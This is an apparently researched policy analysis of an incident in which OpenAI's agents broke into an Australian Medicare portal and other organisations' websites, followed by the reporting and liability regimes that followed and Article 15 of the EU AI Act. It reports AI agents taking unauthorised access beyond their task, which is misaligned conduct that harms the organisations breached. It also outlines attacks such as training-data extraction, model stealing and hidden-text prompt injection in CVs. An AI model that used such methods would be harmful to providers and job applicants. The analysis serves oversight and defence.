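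Such behaviour also seems to be rare, so it is hard to find in testing. If each of the 100 organisations was affected by a separate run, out of a billion runs in total, the rate would be one in ten million. At that rate, a developer would need about 30 million test runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The real rate among agents with access to live websites must be higher, because many of OpenAI's runs presumably had no such access, and the search was still going on. Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations' websites, and The Wall Street Journal has reported that Google's Gemini broke into three companies.

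### Failures around the agent

OpenAI could have limited the damage without changing the model, by restricting what the agent could reach. A list of permitted websites would probably not have been enough, because a portal of Medicare statistics is a useful source for research on Australian medical spending and might well have been on the list. OpenAI could instead have given the agent saved copies of web pages, or used ordinary software to check what the agent sent to outside servers and block anything that looked like an intrusion. Either measure has a drawback, since an agent that never deals with the live web gets less practice at the work its developer wants to sell.

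The portal was also insecure. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". If so, a criminal could probably have found the same flaw. Services Australia could start fixing it only because OpenAI had reported it, and Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the agency might never have discovered the breach otherwise. An agency that cannot detect intrusions has to rely on intruders to report them, which most do not.

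OpenAI emailed its warning about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox where Services Australia collects tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and the agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check. Kwon explained that OpenAI's staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. This is partly understandable, because the inbox exists for people who find flaws. However, OpenAI was also admitting that its own system had used the flaw to get in, and it should have told somebody senior enough to act on that.

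The government was also slow. Validation began only after the weekend, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. A strict deadline for OpenAI would not have shortened this delay. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* explains part of it. The review found that Australia's procedures for cyber incidents work well for malicious attacks but were not designed for an accidental break-in by an AI company's agent. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

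### OpenAI's apology and its reporting framework

OpenAI apologised in a post dated 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Kwon repeated the apology in parliament. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company admitted it should have told the government sooner. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it is better to warn people with partial information. An early warning may be wrong or too vague to use, but an agency with a security flaw in its website needs to know about the flaw more than it needs the agent's full history.

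The company announced changes to deal with both delays. White reports that OpenAI now aims to report such incidents immediately, and has set up an "immediate intervention" system for cases where it finds that its agents are capable of unauthorised actions. It was also spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of past records for other incidents, using some 7,000 dedicated processors. Kwon said the share of its computing power used to improve alignment (getting models to act as people intend) had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". These are large commitments, but the figures come from OpenAI, and the amount spent is a poor guide to how many incidents the search will miss.

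On 16 September, between the email to Services Australia and Albanese's announcement, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The voluntary framework sets out which kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI will disclose, how it will investigate them and what each report will contain. OpenAI released it with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

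The framework is useful because researchers can study the cases and other developers can look for the same behaviour in their own models. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides what counts as an incident and when to tell the public. Outsiders cannot tell how complete the record is, because any of the 19 published cases may affect many of the 100 organisations. Australians learned of the Medicare breach from their prime minister a week after the framework appeared. The tabled messages show that government staff worried the company would announce the breach before they were ready, and publishing details of a flaw before its owner has repaired it can invite attacks. OpenAI may therefore have had a good reason to keep quiet, but a company with a bad reason could have behaved the same way.

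OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to report them. Their support makes such a law easier to pass. It is also unsurprising, because both companies already disclose some incidents, and a legal duty would impose the same embarrassment on competitors that disclose nothing.

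### What Australia plans to require

The rapid review produced 18 recommendations, which the government published and accepted in full on 10 November. It initially withheld the report itself, which Albanese said was for national security reasons, but the report has since appeared on the department's website. Several recommendations are less firm than the headlines about them. The third is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. The fourth is to explore ways to make it easier to report incidents and near misses promptly, such as legal protection for companies that come forward.

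Albanese also said at his press conference that AI companies will have to report breaches and that a new regulator will be able to impose "significant penalties", according to the Express Tribune's Reuters story. The government plans to introduce the legislation in parliament in 2027. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the standards would apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, those that build the most capable models.

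The government has six obligations in mind, which Bot Mutiny lists from a Guardian report:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

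The first of these fits the Medicare case best. The agent was internal and lacked the normal safeguards, and OpenAI says the incidents happened during training and evaluation, so a law that applied only when a company released a product would have missed them. Independent evaluation would probably have helped less, because an outside tester who examined the finished model might never have seen how an earlier version behaved without its safeguards. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, says third parties would carry out the evaluations, while Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government's AI Safety Institute would. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where qualified evaluators would come from.

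Enforcement may be difficult when the company and its computers are abroad. Australia has some leverage over OpenAI, which is a partner in a planned 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney that still needs approval from state authorities. The review recommends gaining more leverage of this kind by encouraging frontier companies to set up research and safety work in the country. That could work, although a government seeking a company's investment may hesitate to fine it. A developer with no business in Australia would have much less to lose by ignoring the regulator, even though its agents could reach the same websites.

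### Whether existing reporting laws would apply

Two American states have already passed laws on reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

Both states count the time from when the developer learns of the incident, so their limits should be compared with the 29 days or more for which OpenAI knew of the break-in, rather than the 83 days between the break-in and OpenAI's email. Twenty-nine days is about twice California's limit and almost ten times New York's. Only a duty to monitor agents could have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed the break-in, because a reporting deadline doesn't start to run until the company knows of the incident.

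Neither law would probably have covered the breach even if both had been in force. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control over a model that causes death or injury; and a model's deception of its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophic risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Medicare breach injured nobody and fell far below the financial threshold, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI.

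New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition, which included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A lawyer could at least have argued that the Medicare breach met that test. The state later amended the act to follow California's definitions closely. This made it easier for companies to comply with both states' laws, but it also excluded most incidents like this one.

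Both laws also have the developer report to state officials, not to the victim. Services Australia needed to hear about the breach of its portal within hours, and a confidential report to an office in Sacramento or Albany might not have reached it. The fines are modest. New York's maximum for a first violation is about two days' spending on OpenAI's search of its old records, or $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

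Australian law had a different gap. The company that knew about the intrusion had no duty to tell the victim, which was unaware of it. The Straits Times mentions new rules that require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, but laws of this type generally apply to the organisation that was breached. Carly Kind, Australia's privacy commissioner, objects that AI companies calling for new regulation "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already". She is right that ordinary duties to keep systems secure also apply to AI companies. But privacy law mainly protects personal information, so it would be hard to base a duty to notify on it if the agent took none.

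### Criminal and civil liability

To convict a person of breaking into a government computer, prosecutors normally have to prove that the person meant to get in and knew they had no permission. An AI agent is not a person in law, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Reuters, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking". OpenAI will not face criminal penalties, according to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether this was because the company had technically broken no law.

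To close this gap, the review's eighth recommendation is that officials consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a separate "failure to prevent" offence. A company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct would commit the offence if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer need to find an employee who intended the break-in. Australia has had a similar offence since 2024 for companies whose staff or agents bribe foreign officials, with a defence for those that had adequate procedures.

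In bribery cases, courts and companies have many years of practice in deciding which procedures are adequate. There is much less agreement on what counts as a reasonable step to stop an AI agent from exceeding its task. In the June incident, a court might point to OpenAI's missing safeguards and the open access to live websites. In a closer case, a company could face prosecution for a failure that no known method would have prevented. The six obligations could help, because a regulator that specifies the security controls it expects also gives courts a standard for judging reasonable steps.

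Criminal liability could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and the victim might never have found it. If such a search can produce evidence for a prosecution, a company's lawyers may advise against thorough searches. This is presumably why the review also suggests protecting companies that report incidents, much as existing rules limit how the government may use information about cyber attacks. The protection should have limits, or a careless company could escape liability just by reporting promptly. A reasonable compromise would be to treat companies that report promptly with leniency and to punish concealment much more severely than the incident itself.

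In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Because the bill covers unintended actions, developers could not defend themselves by saying that nobody meant the agent to break in. Under a rule like this, an agency in Services Australia's position could try to recover the cost of investigating the breach and checking its systems, and OpenAI could reply that the agency's own insecure portal caused some of that cost.

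The Medicare case is also an easy one for such a rule, because OpenAI both developed and ran the agent. When a business buys an agent, gives it broad permissions and sets it a badly worded task, the developer may have had little chance to prevent the damage. Making the developer always pay would give the business less reason to be careful, while always charging the business would weaken the developer's incentive to train agents that stop at access restrictions. Dividing liability according to who controlled what would be fairer, but it would bring back the problem of proving who was responsible.

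Liability also has little effect on harms that victims never discover. If only one victim in 20 finds out, a developer that fully compensates those who do still pays for only a twentieth of the harm. A duty to notify victims would correct much of this shortfall, so liability and notification rules work better together.

### How much a minor breach can justify

Albanese described the direct implications of the breach as "minor" and said there was a clear indication that the agent had not obtained anyone's personal details. He added that similar behaviour might have more serious effects elsewhere. Critics could reasonably ask why a breach that hurt nobody should lead to a regulator and possibly a new criminal offence.

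The small harm is poor evidence that the behaviour is safe. The harm was small largely because the portal held mainly statistics, and nothing on the public record suggests that the agent stopped because it recognised that something was private. Aviation authorities investigate near misses because the same error on another day can end in a collision. But a possible worse outcome can be used to justify almost any rule, so the argument for governance needs evidence about how often such incidents happen and how severe they get. The evidence on frequency is fairly strong, since one company's agents affected more than 100 organisations. There is much less evidence on severity, and the Medicare breach adds little to it.

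This is enough to justify a duty to report. Reporting costs a developer little compared with the search OpenAI is already paying for. The developer is also often the only party that knows, and Services Australia had never chosen to deal with OpenAI's agents. Reports would also supply the missing evidence on severity. The definition should cover any unauthorised access by an agent, however small the damage, because a threshold of death or $1 billion would exclude almost all near misses. The criminal offence has weaker support so far, and the government could reasonably wait for a year or two of reports before deciding how to draft it.

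Neither measure would make the portal more secure. In October the government took down several of its websites for urgent repairs after researchers abroad used AI to find flaws in a widely used programming language. A reporting law can bind OpenAI and Anthropic, which have said they would welcome one, but not a criminal who runs an altered open-weight model. The review therefore recommends replacing old technology, keeping fewer government systems on the open internet, and using AI for defence. That work may do more than anything in the 2027 bill to protect the records Australians most want to keep safe.

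## Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates legal duties to address several present weaknesses of AI systems. It covers companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems' output people use there. Its strictest general requirements are for systems classed as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, justifies these requirements by citing risks "inherent to AI systems", including unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, and vulnerability to attack. Article 15 sets the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and does not apply to anyone until December 2027.

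### Which systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an independent assessment of the product. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task, but not if it profiles people.

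The 2026 amendment narrowed the product group. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. Industrial machinery moves to its own law. The Commission has also issued draft guidelines on classification, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

Few of the systems in the earlier cases would be high-risk under the Act. It leaves driverless cars mainly to vehicle law, which is to adopt similar requirements later. Annex III covers AI that helps a judge research the law, but not a chatbot that a lawyer uses to write a brief. It also does not list email assistants or agents that research medical spending.

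### The five paragraphs

Paragraph 1 of the official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Consistency matters because software changes after sale. Waymo, for example, says its cars handled stopped school buses properly until an update.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. Paragraph 3 contains the most definite duty, that the system's instructions must state its accuracy and the metrics used.

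Paragraph 4 covers failures not caused by an attacker. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The paragraph lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible measures. Recital 75, part of the explanatory text before the law's articles, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when something goes wrong.

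The same paragraph deals with feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. Suppose hiring software wrongly gives low scores to people with gaps in their careers. Employers then hire few of them, so the software receives almost no evidence that they do well, and its next version repeats the mistake. A developer must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. One way to reduce it is to put forward some lower-ranked applicants at random and learn from how they perform.

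Paragraph 5 covers attackers. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, where someone tampers with a ready-made component, such as a downloaded model
- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information from or about the model
- model flaws, which the Act does not define

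The list does not mention prompt injection, but the wording allows for other attacks. The Act also describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake, which arguably covers hidden instructions.

### Confidentiality attacks

A trained model can reveal parts of its training data. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave commercial models the opening words of a novel and repeatedly asked them to continue. After jailbreaking Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from it almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% without a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 produced 4%. A famous novel is easier to extract than a job applicant's CV because the novel's text appears many times on the web, while the CV might appear once or never. Rare text can be extracted too. In 2023, researchers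 including Nasr and Carlini spent about $200 to extract more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT, some with personal contact details, by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

A related attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data. Even that can be harmful if the data came from, say, an addiction clinic.

Developers can delete duplicates and personal details before training, and block outputs that match long passages of the training data. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible trained models S, it requires

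P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

A small ε means that one record can hardly change the result, so an attacker can learn little about that record. δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Developers achieve this by limiting the influence of each record and adding noise during training. In 2025 Google trained a language model called VaultGemma from scratch with ε = 2, which meant one record could change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most about 7.4. The model performed roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Each record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so facts that appear in many sequences have less protection.

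Other attackers want to copy the model itself. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how to recover the weights in a language model's last layer through a company's service. This layer multiplies a list of d internal numbers by a fixed table of weights to give every possible token a score, so the scores can vary in only d independent ways. An attacker who reconstructs many full lists of scores can therefore work out d and the table, up to a change of coordinates. This cost less than $20 for two small OpenAI models, which had d = 1,024 and d = 2,048. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features that made the attack possible.

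That attack recovered a single layer. A competitor can get more practical value by training its own model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. These are Anthropic's figures, and they measure the size of the effort, not how much of Claude's ability the companies copied. Providers can limit requests, withhold scores and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. These measures only slow copying, because any useful answer can also be used as training material.

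### Duties for the most capable models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, whatever people use them for. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must run tests that include adversarial attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

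A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 requires signatories to name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least their own insiders and outsiders not working for a state. They must track everywhere they store model weights, encrypt the weights, limit which staff can access them, and have their security tested. They must also guard against a model copying itself out of their control. A model is exempt from these security measures if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

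The Code gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in. But that deadline might not have applied, because the agent was internal and the victim was outside the EU. The report would also have gone to officials, not the victim, as under the Californian and New York laws.

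### How the duties apply to agents

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk. An agent that reads CVs and invites people to interviews must meet Article 15, and the developer of the model inside it may also have duties under Article 55. For an agent that manages someone's inbox, only the model's developer has security duties of this kind.

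An employer that turns a general-purpose agent into a hiring tool can become its "provider", the party responsible for meeting Article 15. The amended Act requires the original provider to give the employer test access and information about known failures, but this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. An employer that uses the agent for hiring despite this prohibition has to prove the robustness of a system it knows little about. It probably shouldn't use the agent for hiring at all, but a small business may not realise that until something goes wrong.

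Gardhouse and colleagues also consider accuracy and consistency poor measures of an agent's performance, and think robustness comes closest to a good one. They describe an agent that ran a vending machine in Anthropic's offices much better after an upgrade, but then lost more than $1,000 at The Wall Street Journal and gave away a PlayStation. Nearly every individual sale may have gone through correctly, but the agent failed over a series of decisions, and staff had learned how to talk it into bad ones.

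The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity at least defines indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the system reads) and has a clause on threats to generative AI. The amended Act also lists "Agentic AI" among the emerging technologies that assessment bodies can apply for approval to assess, but most high-risk systems in Annex III do not need an outside assessment.

### Standards and the new dates

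An engineer cannot test whether a system reaches an "appropriate level" without knowing what to measure and which result is good enough. EU product law normally leaves these details to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it matches the law, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but must then make the whole case themselves.

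The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies writing them, did not publish the first until July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). That standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, and does not specify how accurate or secure a system has to be. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 standards from the same committee as still in development.

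AI is hard to standardise because systems behave partly at random, depend on their data, change over time and lack mature tests (Galisai, 2026). Galisai proposes general standards for the process and the evidence, with a separate profile for each sector to set the thresholds. This seems sensible, since an error rate that is tolerable in an exam-marking tool may be unacceptable in a medical device. Under this approach, however, a company cannot judge from the general standard alone whether its result is good enough.

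To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on delayed standards that win enough support in public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments from the consultation will then be left for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster process could undermine consensus. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Her concern is reasonable, because the standards will largely determine what the law means in practice.

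Lawmakers cited the missing standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Systems | Original date for Article 15 | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

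A system already on the market when Article 15 starts to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Developers can keep selling an older design unchanged. The exemption will probably matter less for AI than for lifts, because AI companies redesign their products more often, but it gives them a reason to delay major improvements.

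The most important standard for paragraph 5 is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft on cybersecurity known as prEN 18282. It has clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five problems. Other clauses cover testing, including red teaming, and the criteria for passing. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a company can use another and justify the choice in its documents.

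iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. The quality management standard took 94 days from adoption to legal effect, going by the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. At that pace, companies would have about seven and a half months to apply the cybersecurity standard before December 2027. Given the delays so far, they may well have less.

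ETSI, a third standards body, released a different European standard, EN 304 223, in the winter of 2025–26. It builds on a British government code and sets out 13 security principles for AI, from design to the disposal of data and models. It is not limited to high-risk systems. Companies can use it now to organise their security work, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

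### Evidence for software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a small company sells software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. The software is high-risk because Annex III covers recruitment. The company does not have to follow a particular method, but its file might contain the following.

| Duty | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Agreement with experienced recruiters on CVs the model has not seen, overall and for relevant groups |
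| Resilience to errors | Changes in rank when the same CV arrives as a scan, in two columns or with typing errors |
| Feedback loops | Results for lower-ranked applicants whom employers interviewed at random |
| Data poisoning | The origin of every set of hiring records, and checks for tampering |
| Model poisoning | The supplier of the underlying model, and a hash showing that nobody has altered the file |
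| Adversarial examples | Success rate of CVs with hidden text such as "rank this person first" |
| Confidentiality attacks | Attempts to extract other applicants' details or copy the model, and limits on requests |
| Model flaws | A log of known failures, with repairs and repeat tests |

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* similarly looks for documented error rates and limits, and for recorded tests under difficult conditions.

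A single accuracy figure can hide much worse performance for one group. Say the software finds 94% of the good applicants who trained in the country and 74% of those who trained abroad (invented figures). If one good applicant in ten trained abroad, the overall rate is still 92%. Annex IV of the Act, which lists what the technical file must contain, therefore requires accuracy figures for the specific groups on whom the company intends the system to be used. Accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct answer. If the company measures agreement with past hiring decisions, software that copies a biased recruiter will look very accurate.

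The security results are harder to judge. If hidden text gets an unsuitable applicant shortlisted in 2% of tests, and 200 people try it for a job with 20 places on the shortlist, about four of those places will go to cheats. If only five people try it, usually none of them will succeed. The company could reduce the problem cheaply by having the software read an image of each page, which would show only what a person could see. Even without an official pass mark, an inspector could fairly ask why a company had not done this.

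For most uses in Annex III, nobody outside the company has to review this file before the product goes on sale. The company assesses itself, signs a declaration and keeps the documents in case an authority asks for them. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). The quality of the evidence will therefore depend a good deal on whether companies expect anyone to check it.

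### The legal critique

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) examine how Article 15 fits with research on machine learning in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, and find important terms unclear. "Appropriate" has no defined measure, and the requirement in paragraph 4 that systems be "as resilient as possible" might seem stricter than the appropriate level required in paragraph 1.

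They also object to the way the Act divides the subject. Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, while the Act puts accidents under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. If the hiring software misreads a CV because of an odd layout, paragraph 4 applies, but if the applicant chose that layout to fool it, paragraph 5 applies, even though the model's error is the same. The label can matter because, under the amended Act, a product that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, automatically satisfies Article 15's cybersecurity requirements but not its robustness requirement. Article 55 requires cybersecurity for the most capable models but does not mention robustness as such.

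There is also no known method for proving that a large model is robust in general. The guarantees for image models cover only very small changes, and NIST's proof about guardrails suggests that some successful attack will always remain. If Article 15 required systems to resist every attempt to fool them, companies could not lawfully sell any.

Article 15 requires only an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9, on risk management, allows some risk to remain if the company can judge it acceptable, and the draft cybersecurity standard states that companies cannot eliminate every risk. Other laws use similarly open terms, such as "reasonable care", and courts gradually give them meaning. This is a good answer to the charge that Article 15 demands the impossible, but a weaker one to the charge that it is vague, because courts will need years to build up decisions.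 Until then, two companies with the same test results could reach opposite conclusions about whether their products are legal.

### Cost and American opposition

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a high-risk system priced at about €170,000, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs are 5% to 9% of the price. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting up a new quality management system far higher, at €193,000 to €330,000. A large company can spread this cost over many products, but for a firm with one product and ten employees it could be decisive. These estimates predate the Act's final text.

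Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations, including the AI developers Mistral and Helsing. Their paper, *European AI Standards*, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance. Without them, each company has to pay lawyers and engineers to work out what "appropriate" means. Lawmakers largely accepted this argument. In the amendment, they acknowledged that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected and let small firms use simpler documents and quality systems. European banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

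The industry's case is strongest on timing and paperwork. It is weaker on testing, because a company that sells hiring software should want to know whether hidden text can manipulate the software, even if no law requires the test. The delay also leaves applicants without the protection of Article 15 for another 16 months, and those whom faulty software rejects may never learn that software was involved.

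The American government objects to this kind of law more generally. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). American companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe will have to follow the Act regardless, so the position matters mainly as pressure on the EU to weaken or postpone it. Such a broad objection also lumps together very different duties. Publishing an error rate costs little once a company has measured it, and the information helps customers choose a better product. A duty to withstand attacks that nobody yet knows how to stop is much harder to justify, unless regulators interpret "appropriate" with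 some restraint.
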